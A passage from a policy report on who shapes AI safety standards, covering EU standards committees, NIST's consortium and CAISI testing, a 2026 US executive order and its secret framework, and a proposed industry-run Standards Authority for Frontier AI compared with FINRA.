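National mirror committees have more influence on the votes, and a few publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French committee, while industry held more than half the seats. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. On the Dutch committee, industry held 30 of the 52 seats.

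Even full lists would not show who does the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about 20 people followed the subject and at most five wrote the standards. Companies can also sit on several national committees at once. An expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to make very similar points, and that they all turned out to have the same manager. Consultants do not have to say publicly who pays them. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position.

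Drafting gives companies another advantage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties explained that a working group often begins with a blank page and a call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can offer it as a starting point, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. Even so, civil society members told the investigators that their participation in working groups was improving the protection of rights. Dornier was waiting to see whether those improvements would survive the votes.

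The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied civil society participation in standards-setting in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), before the AI Act was final. It analysed the draft law, held workshops and polls, and interviewed JTC 21 experts, people with wider experience of standards, and civil society organisations. Most of the experts described prohibitive barriers, including the time required, a complex and opaque process, and industry dominance. The sample was small, partly because the names of JTC 21's experts were secret, and few people at the civil society workshop knew enough about standardisation to contribute with confidence. The institute called the research inconclusive.

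The paper's more important argument, which does not depend on the number of interviews, is that the EU's system wrongly assumes that legislators make the political choices and standards bodies only fill in technical details. The AI Act is so general that somebody still has to decide, for instance, how accurate a biometric identification system must be. If JTC 21 avoids the question by specifying only procedures and documents, each company will decide for itself. Adding civil society members would bring in missing knowledge, but it would not give a standards committee the authority to interpret human rights law.

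### The case against standardising the frontier

Roberts and Ziosi, of the University of Oxford, interviewed 50 standards experts. They chose people with different backgrounds, including those who write standards, those who use them in government and companies, and members of rival bodies such as industry consortia. This variety makes the study good at finding arguments and obstacles, but the study cannot show how common each view is. The interviews were about bias in large language models, which Roberts and Ziosi treat as one example, not as typical of every risk.

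Bias shows why an international standard can be hard to write. Under the American "four-fifths rule", a selection process may be discriminatory if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If an employer interviews 50% of male applicants and 38% of female applicants, the ratio is 76%, which is below the threshold. One interviewee said that a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in the United Kingdom. Language models make the problem harder because they produce text for many purposes, and there is often no list of accepted and rejected applicants to compare.

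The interviewees also said that civil society, small firms and the Global South were underrepresented. One said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Yet some of the best-known AI developers, such as OpenAI, were largely absent. They had no tradition of working in these bodies and little need to, since their products, unlike internet equipment, work without a common standard.

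Roberts and Ziosi conclude that bodies like ISO should write higher-level standards for well-understood problems, such as how a company organises its risk management, rather than try to standardise the frontier. This is partly because ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to develop. Roberts and Ziosi would leave detailed, fast-changing test methods to industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, which would work as partners with the standards bodies.

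This would put each task where the expertise is, but it would also move some important choices into informal venues. A formal standard might require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities "thoroughly", while a consortium with no seat for unions or rights groups decides how many attempts the model gets at each question. A partnership would protect the public better if the formal body published the test method for comment before referring to it in a standard.

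Comparing companies' safety frameworks with international risk standards gives some support to the Oxford argument. A typical framework for frontier models names specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and the test results that would trigger stronger safeguards. ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on managing AI risk, describes a general process for setting criteria and identifying, analysing, reducing and monitoring risks. A developer could follow this process carefully and still use a poor test of whether its model helps with biological weapons, or use a good test without having set the criteria beforehand or kept proper records.

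The comparison also suggests that formal bodies have more to offer frontier developers than the phrase "do not standardise the frontier" implies. Setting criteria in advance and keeping records are well-established practices that a company can apply even to a newly trained model. But ISO's guidance, like companies' own frameworks, leaves the organisation to set its own risk criteria.

### Late standards, and none yet for frontier models

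The Commission wanted JTC 21's standards in 2025, but the first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so only at the end of October. The board overseeing the work had just taken two decisions to support the committee, as ETUC reported in November. CEN and CENELEC also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard straight after a successful enquiry, without a second vote, and assigned a small group of experts to finish the most delayed drafts. This saved time, but moving the drafting to a smaller group reduced civil society's influence, which is greatest in working groups.

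The delay was one reason for postponing the law's duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin in August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they will now begin in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. This gives companies more time to prepare, but job applicants and other people these systems assess will wait longer for protection.

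None of these standards will specify how to evaluate a frontier model, because the 2023 request was about high-risk systems. The AI Act also allows standards for general-purpose models, and the code of practice substitutes for them until they exist. If the Commission requested such a standard at the start of 2027, it would be ready in 2033 at the present average pace, or in 2031 if the proposed reform works as intended.

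International work is at an early stage too. Roberts and Ziosi mention an update to SC 42's basic vocabulary to cover advanced AI, and a project at the engineering association IEEE on criteria for evaluating language models. They found weak links between the formal standards bodies and the government institutes that develop model evaluations. Joining a standards committee does not give members access to unreleased models.

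### Proposed remedies

#### Paying people to take part

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed adding more categories of organisation to Annex III, increasing funding to match, and giving more StandICT grants to people from civil society, including those who join national delegations, which have votes. It also suggested a central hub to help specialists contribute without having to learn the whole system.

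Grants need to last more than a year if experts take 18 months to become effective. Short grants can also slow the committee down by bringing in newcomers more often. Some of the Oxford interviewees complained that newcomers reopened questions the group had almost settled. Grants also cannot remove the imbalance in numbers. Funding one expert to work 40 hours a week instead of five would help a great deal, but a company could still send several people through several countries.

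#### Opening the drafts

The 2026 proposal would create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law for free, following the court judgment that Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know won in 2024. This would help people check whether a company has complied. But to influence a standard, a group needs to see the drafts while the wording can still change, along with the comments on them and the reasons any comments were rejected. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint asked for the minutes and working documents to be public.

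Standards bodies sell their texts, so they have a financial reason to resist making their work public. Experts may also speak less openly if journalists can quote them. Publishing drafts and anonymous summaries of the arguments would avoid exposing individual experts, but it would not show whether several similar comments came from one company. That is a reason to publish participants' employers and paying clients as well.

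#### Bringing in rights expertise

In its request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights. A discrimination lawyer can tell a working group that its proposed measure of bias ignores people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, so the engineers can change it, but the lawyer cannot decide on everyone's behalf how much discrimination is acceptable. ANEC therefore wants the Commission to keep final responsibility for checking standards against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, with a permanent assessment team from several disciplines replacing the present consultants.

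The European Disability Forum goes further. Its deputy director argued at a March 2026 hearing that the EU should not outsource these standards at all and that an accountable body with balanced representation should write them instead, according to a summary by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory committee.

#### Specifications written by the Commission

The AI Act lets the Commission itself adopt *common specifications*, which give companies that follow them the same presumption of compliance as a cited standard. It may do so if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver standards that insufficiently address fundamental rights. The power extends to general-purpose models, and the Commission must consult the Advisory Forum while drafting. The new standardisation proposal treats common specifications as a fallback, whereas the Ada Lovelace Institute saw them as a way to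 increase democratic control. The institute also suggested creating a public benchmarking body to answer substantive questions that JTC 21 avoids.

With common specifications, the Commission, a public authority, would decide what counts as an acceptable risk. Voters and courts could hold it to account more easily than a private committee. The Commission would still need technical help, much of it from the companies concerned. The rules on common specifications would not prevent it from holding separate workshops for providers, as it did for the code of practice.

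## US government testing agreements and consultations

At the start of 2024, organisations across the United States could apply to help the federal government work out how to test AI models. By November 2026, the government was refusing to release a seven-page document on how it reviews the most capable models. The earlier, more open work took place at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate companies.

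### The NIST consortium

NIST announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023 and gave organisations 75 days to send a letter of interest. More than 600 did. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, the consortium had over 200 members in February 2024 and later grew to more than 280. Companies, universities and civil society organisations joined.

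Each consortium member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. VentureBeat's *White House touts new AI safety consortium* reported that members also paid $1,000 a year. The government can contribute staff and equipment under such a contract but not money, so a charity had to pay its own staff, which probably cost far more than the fee. NIST kept control of the results and warned that it might not use everything members submitted.

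The members worked in nine areas. Several were about testing, including how to detect harmful capabilities and how to attack a model to find its weaknesses. Two others, workforce skills and how people make sense of AI, were obvious places for trade unions and consumer groups to contribute. NIST promised that the work would be "open and transparent". According to NIST, members met in December 2024 and presented results such as a template for voluntary reports on how an organisation manages AI risks.

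In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and refocused it on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the promotion of American AI technology. Existing members had to sign an amended agreement. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests they had slowed.

NIST announced that six task groups had replaced the nine areas. One drafts testing standards, and others work on evaluation methods, documentation templates and a toolkit for assessing AI's risks and impacts. A fifth works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on flaws that make language models unreliable for intelligence analysis. The sixth covers chemical and biological security. No group is dedicated to workforce skills or how people use AI.

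Applying to join NIST's AI Consortium is now easier, because NIST accepts letters at any time and considers complete ones in the order they arrive. But according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, an organisation must name everyone who contributes to its work, even informally. A small group therefore can't ask an academic to look over a test method without naming them. NIST alone also decides who may join any separate research on national security, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

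Members have little freedom to talk about the consortium in public. Under the amended agreement, they may describe it only with one approved paragraph. They may repost NIST's own announcements, but must send NIST the draft of any outside article, such as an opinion piece, for clearance. These terms are a very small burden for a company but a larger one for an advocacy group, which often relies mainly on publicity to put pressure on officials. For example, a group that thinks the consortium is neglecting discrimination would need NIST's approval to say so in a newspaper.

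### Public comments and zero drafts

A group that doesn't want to sign an agreement can submit comments when NIST publishes draft guidance and asks for them, as can anyone else, without paying a fee or being screened. Because the guidance is voluntary, NIST does not have to respond to the comments.

NIST's guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models show how hard it is to trace the effect of these comments. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and, after a public consultation, a second in January 2025. The second draft put more weight on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools, and said more about open-weight models. Some civil society groups favoured this direction, which suited open-source advocates as well as companies that released such models, so the drafts alone don't show whose comments persuaded NIST.

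NIST has also tried to involve people before a standards committee begins its work. In 2025 it started a pilot project on *zero drafts*, thorough preliminary versions of standards based on contributions from interested groups. NIST then submits them to the private organisations that develop standards. This could make it less likely that a committee starts from one company's internal policy, as can happen in Europe. A consumer group that gets a good definition into the zero draft does not have to persuade the committee to replace a company's definition later.

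The definition still needs the approval of the standards committee, which can rewrite anything it receives and may not include the consumer group. Since the 2026 reorganisation, one of the consortium's task groups has been responsible for the zero draft on AI testing. The people most closely involved in the drafting will therefore be those who accepted the membership agreement and its limits on public statements.

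### Testing agreements with developers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests models before their release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have given CAISI access since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also signed agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

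Each agreement is between the government and one company, so rights groups and unions have no role in it. Outsiders know which companies signed and have seen some of the test results. In late 2024 the institute published findings from tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It published evaluations of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Those reports gave independent researchers findings to check and businesses a warning about security flaws.

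In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Republican senator Ted Budd objected later that month. In his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026), he argued that open findings help the whole research community, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as far as possible. He also supported a strong role for the National Security Agency and wanted it to work with CAISI.

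The James Madison Institute defends CAISI's voluntary tests for a different reason. It fears that a government with the power to block a model's release could demand political concessions in exchange for allowing it. Civil liberties groups may share that fear even if they want stricter safety rules than the institute.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed the order on 2 June, and the White House published its full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order told several agencies, including the Treasury and the NSA, to set up two things within 60 days.

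The first is a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. It includes a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The thresholds in Europe and California use training compute, which outsiders can roughly estimate, but nobody without access to the classified tests can check whether the NSA has classed the right models as covered.

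The order's definition also depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. There may be good reasons to begin with cyberattacks, but the public could have commented on which dangers to include.

The second is a voluntary framework, which the agencies had to design "with AI developers". The order mentions no public consultation. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government helps choose these partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If partners receive a model two weeks before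 everyone else, the government could have it up to 44 days before the public does.

Developers had ways to influence the order before it was signed. Trump postponed a signing planned for 21 May, reportedly after calls from the former White House AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The lobbying firm BGR compared a May draft with the signed text in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The draft allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some people in industry wanted 14. The final figure was 30 days, closer to the industry position than to the draft. Officials may have had their own reasons for a shorter period, and because there was no public consultation, there are no public comments that would settle whether industry influenced the change.

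The order's practical effect may have been small at first. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes it as largely extending companies' existing practices to more federal agencies. For civil society, however, the order moved the main decisions from NIST, which regularly asks for public comments, to security agencies that seldom do.

### Whether the framework is really voluntary

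The order says it does not authorise compulsory licences or approval before release. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It released the model widely in July, after the administration reportedly gave its approval.

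The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps add up to a licensing system, though none creates one alone. A company that has seen a competitor lose access to its market will think carefully before refusing a "voluntary" request. The think tank is a progressive critic of the administration, but it concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

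According to Just Security, an online journal on national security law, compulsory licensing would need a legal basis that the order does not invoke, and courts would quickly stop it without one. But someone would have to sue, and a developer that expects to need the government's goodwill for its next model has a reason to comply quietly. The order also states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court.

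The voluntary label also affects who gets to comment, because agencies are only required to invite and answer public comments on binding rules. If companies treat the framework as compulsory anyway, the government gets much of the effect of a rule without having to consult anyone else.

### Trying to obtain the framework

The White House held meetings on the finished framework on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the government planned to show the text only to participating companies (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Uninvited companies, like rights groups, had no access to it.

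The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group supports rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how the government decides which ones to approve.

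By mid-September, the lawsuit had led the government to hand over 132 pages of records. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) says these revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework itself, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the documents that identify the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the whole arrangement.

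On 30 October the government refused to release any records on its AI pre-release review framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the official index lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged communications within the government, and said it could not separate out any part for release. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

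The August meetings raise doubts about two of these exemptions. If the whole document is classified, officials could properly discuss its contents only with company staff who had security clearances. The text is also harder to call an internal communication once officials have discussed it with the companies it concerns. But officials may have shown the companies only part of the text, or a different version. A judge can read all seven pages in private and compare them with what the companies received.

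*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that by October outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An allied country's testing institute might therefore not know whether it could examine an American model before release.

### Which parts need to stay secret

The government has a good case for keeping some of this material secret. If the NSA published its test problems, developers could train their models on them and the scores would mean little. An enemy might learn from the exact threshold which attacks would succeed against American networks. A list of the organisations that hold copies of an unreleased model would help anyone trying to steal it.

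Each of these dangers applies more to some parts of the framework than to others. The order classifies only the benchmarking process, and it neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

| Material | Danger in publishing all of it | What the government could safely publish |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | Developers could train on them, and attackers could learn from them | The kinds of ability the tests measure |
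| Threshold | It could reveal weak defences, or help a developer stay just below it | A general description of what makes a model covered |
| Test results | They could contain working methods of attack | A summary, once the developer has fixed the problem |
| Trusted partners | Thieves could target them for the unreleased model | The criteria, the number of partners in each sector, and names after release |
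| Procedures | Details of storage and security could help a thief | Deadlines, who decides, and how a developer can object |
| Legal authority | Very little | The laws on which the government relies |

CAISI's earlier reports show that the government can publish test results without explaining how to carry out an attack. Those tests covered less capable models, so officials may now need to leave out more or publish later. That would justify a shorter report, but it would hardly justify refusing to name the law that authorises the reviews.

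Public criteria are most needed for choosing trusted partners, because early access is valuable. The Center for American Progress gives the example of a government that lets one political party use a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but without criteria or a list of partners, the public could not find out if it did.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that need better tools. With published criteria, a hospital association could show that its members qualified and ask why they had been left out. It could also argue that the criteria were unfair to small hospitals without security staff.

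The federation also objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres as outside assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. Because these centres depend on the Defense Department for money rather than on developers, they are better placed to catch technical mistakes than to question the government's choice of which dangers to test for.

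Civil society could influence the next version only if the government released a draft of the unclassified parts while it was still willing to change them. Publishing a summary alone would not be enough. A four-week consultation on the partner criteria could run alongside the classified work without delaying any model already under review.

### What Congress could change

Several bills would give government review of frontier models a firmer legal basis. The Center for American Progress names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. It wants Congress to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model, to let courts review the decision, and perhaps to let Congress overturn it. Because these safeguards would apply after a decision, they would help a company whose model the government had blocked more than a union that wanted the tests to cover workplace surveillance.

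A regulator with power to make binding rules would give civil society groups an earlier chance to participate. The publication Transformer reported in December 2026 that the latest version of the Frontier Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If that regulator made binding rules, it would normally have to invite and answer public comments. That requirement does not cover military or foreign affairs functions, so it might not apply if Congress leaves the job with the NSA instead of giving it to Commerce.

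The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which may leave civil society groups with fewer rules to comment on. An agency can also usually block a single model without consulting the public, because such a decision is not a general rule. To have a say in which dangers models are tested for and what counts as a pass, these groups would need a clause requiring the regulator to consult on its testing criteria, including any in voluntary guidance.

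Federal law could also close existing routes for civil society participation. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If such a law displaced California's rules on frontier developers, civil society groups would lose the public hearings and recorded votes through which they can now seek changes to the state's compute threshold. The Frontier Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Neither approach would automatically give civil society a role in the standards body that leading developers are planning for themselves, because federal duties to consult the public apply to government agencies, not private organisations.

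## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a private body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), that would write safety standards for the most capable AI models and decide who is qualified to audit them. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, from September 2026, the companies intend to run it without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of that year or early in 2027. It had apparently not launched by early December 2026, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from unnamed people who talked to journalists.

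### From a forum to a standards body

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an earlier group, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The forum is a nonprofit that publishes reports on testing and risk management, and its members have agreed to tell one another about certain threats and vulnerabilities. Only companies that build frontier models can join, and they fund the forum. The founders said they would consult civil society about the forum's design, but they didn't give outside groups a vote. The forum can't make a member test a model or delay a release.

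Companies have since joined or created many other venues. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists nine standards groups that the company takes part in, including ISO and IEC's AI committee and the new Appia Foundation, which it helped found. Appia's job is to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. A small charity can't follow all these groups or easily tell in advance which will produce the text that matters.

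In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation.

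### The Hassabis design

The body would first decide which models to examine. It would set minimum scores on a group of benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and treat any model that reached them as "Frontier-class". This would apply to open and closed models from any country, and models that did not reach the minimum scores would be exempt.

Unlike the compute thresholds in Europe and California, benchmarks would cover a small model that turned out to be very capable and exempt a large one that didn't. But a developer learns the benchmark scores only once it has a model to test. A model may also score below the threshold because the tester gave it few attempts or poor tools. Hassabis expects developers to want frontier status for the prestige. That is plausible while the status carries few burdens, but once it brings a test that can block a release, a developer has a reason to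 score just below the threshold.

Developers of frontier models would share them with the body voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, but Hassabis's wording sets a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before launch and still comply. The assessments would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other serious dangers, as well as signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

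The companies would help develop these tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep the questions secret, so that developers couldn't train their models on them. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months. The body would also encourage developers to publish technical details of their models, vet key staff, guard against intruders and pay for safety research.

Review is meant to be voluntary only until the assessment has proved "effective and robust". After that, a frontier model would have to pass it before release in the United States. Hassabis gives no date for this and doesn't say who would judge whether the tests are good enough. Yoshua Bengio, who helped to write the European code of practice, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, as well as independent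 audits of whether companies met the standards. A roadmap could set a date on which review becomes compulsory unless the body publishes reasons for waiting. Companies would then have to argue for a delay in public, whereas without a date they can delay compulsory review by continuing to dispute the tests.

Industry would probably provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive computing and highly paid staff. The board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, but Hassabis doesn't say how many. If companies held eight of 15 seats, they could outvote all the experts and open-source representatives combined. The open-source seats could also go to companies that release open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, rather than to nonprofits such as Mozilla.

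Trade unions, consumer groups and rights organisations have no named seat, and neither do people whom AI systems have harmed. Hassabis writes that technologists alone should not settle how AI changes society, but his examples concern economics, values and the meaning of life after AI has transformed the economy, not which risks the tests should cover. Yet his own list already involves choices of that kind, since it includes watermarks on AI-generated images, which help people to recognise fakes, but not discrimination or surveillance at work.

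### What the companies kept and dropped

The Trump administration considered a version that the government would supervise. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI standards body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which already supervises FINRA. Officials drafted an executive order, but Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it failed to win enough support inside the administration.

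The fullest summary of what happened next is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which is in Chinese and draws on The Information's article. It attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Zuckerberg had also advised Trump against the idea. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved, so the plan for a standards body survived without the supervisor.

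The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were in discussions before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate. OpenAI confirmed the joint work three days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A private authority was not the first choice for two of the companies. In their policy statements, Anthropic had asked for a new government agency and OpenAI for a stronger CAISI, the federal office that already tests some models before release.

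Under the reported plan, SAFA would support third-party testing before a model's release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also turn companies' existing promises into specific practices and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to keep up and wanted to supplement its work with additional tests.

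| | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' plan, as reported | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government supervisor | Yes | None | SEC |
| Main source of money | Industry | The AI companies | Brokerage firms |
| Board | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives, in unstated numbers | Not announced | Public members outnumber industry members |
| Who must take part | Nobody at first, then anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | Undecided | Nearly all brokers who deal with the public |
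| Penalty for refusing | Eventually, no release in the US | Not set out | Fines, suspension or expulsion |
| Public comment on rules | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, through the SEC |

SAFA would maintain the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to be in the first round, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models score highly enough. They might then have to meet standards that their competitors wrote without their input.

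The reported candidates for senior posts come mostly from government and business. They include former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, investor David Friedberg, and former White House advisers Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar. Beth Barnes, founder of the model evaluation nonprofit METR, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. Appointing her would bring in someone from civil society, but advisers normally have no vote. The working group hadn't yet approached everyone on the list, and some may not want the job.

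Certifying auditors may be SAFA's most important power. A nonprofit that tests models would need approval from an organisation that developers fund. If SAFA required auditors to carry expensive insurance or to have worked inside a frontier company, it could exclude most university groups without rejecting any of them by name. Some proposals for AI oversight avoid this by having separate organisations write standards and test models.

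### How FINRA works

FINRA regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules of conduct, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The firms pay for it, but they don't have a majority on its board. When FINRA began work in 2007, it had 23 governors: 11 public members, ten from the industry and two executives of regulatory bodies. Its by-laws still require public governors to outnumber industry governors. The largest firms can't take all the industry seats, because the seven industry governors that member firms elect must include three from small firms, one from a medium-sized firm and three from large ones.

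A "public" governor must have no material business relationship with brokers but needn't represent investors or anyone else, so a professor or a former official may qualify. If SAFA copied this board exactly, it could have a public majority without anyone from a trade union or consumer group.

More of the public control comes from the SEC. FINRA generally has to submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment before approving or rejecting them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative and hear appeals from brokers whom FINRA has punished. A broker who loses there can appeal to a federal court. Because federal law requires nearly every firm that trades for the public to join FINRA, expulsion usually puts a firm out of that business.

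Critics still call FINRA too lenient. Kahn notes that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. If a firm saves $10 million a year by neglecting a rule and has a one-in-four chance each year of a $20 million fine, it gains an average of $5 million a year.

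In 2021 FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million over service outages and misleading information to customers, FINRA's largest penalty at the time. The total included a $57 million fine, about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue of $959 million. The fine was more than token, but Robinhood's revenue nearly doubled in 2021.

SLCG, a consultancy that advises securities litigation firms, looked at FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA had not applied the label to any firm in the first year, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG's clients may profit from such findings, but SLCG used public records of complaints and sanctions, so anyone can check the result.

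### Without the SEC

*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no equivalent overseer and is unlikely to get one. FINRA's record strengthens this objection. If a self-regulator is lenient even under government oversight, one that answers only to its members will probably be more lenient.

SAFA could write penalties into its membership contract, but it would have to soften any rule that would make an important member leave. FINRA can impose much more expensive rules, because a broker that leaves has to give up most of its business.

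Civil society would also lose the chance to comment to an independent regulator. A consumer group that dislikes a proposed FINRA rule can write to the SEC, which doesn't depend on brokers for its budget and can reject the rule. If SAFA decided that ten attempts at each dangerous question were enough for a weapons test, a group that wanted a thousand could complain only to SAFA or the companies that fund it. None of the reports about SAFA mentions a public consultation, so there are no outside comments yet whose effect could be traced.

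Developers can still come under pressure to meet a private standard, even if no law requires it. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, points out that members of a standards body may agree among themselves not to use a product that the body has found unsafe, and that insurers sometimes refuse to cover products that don't meet approved standards. If insurers, banks or government buyers demanded SAFA's approval, developers would have to take it seriously. SAFA would then protect the public better, but its decisions about acceptable risk would also affect many more people who had no part in them.

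### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about SAFA, President Trump signed a short agreement on AI safety with leaders of six companies. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

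1. Controls within the company to monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. These should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board of directors to receive reports from everyone else and make sure that problems are fixed.

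All the reports therefore go to the company's own board. An outside auditor who found that a safeguard had failed would tell the committee, but Mascellino mentions no duty to tell the public. The auditor checks only whether the controls work, and the company still decides how much remaining risk is acceptable.

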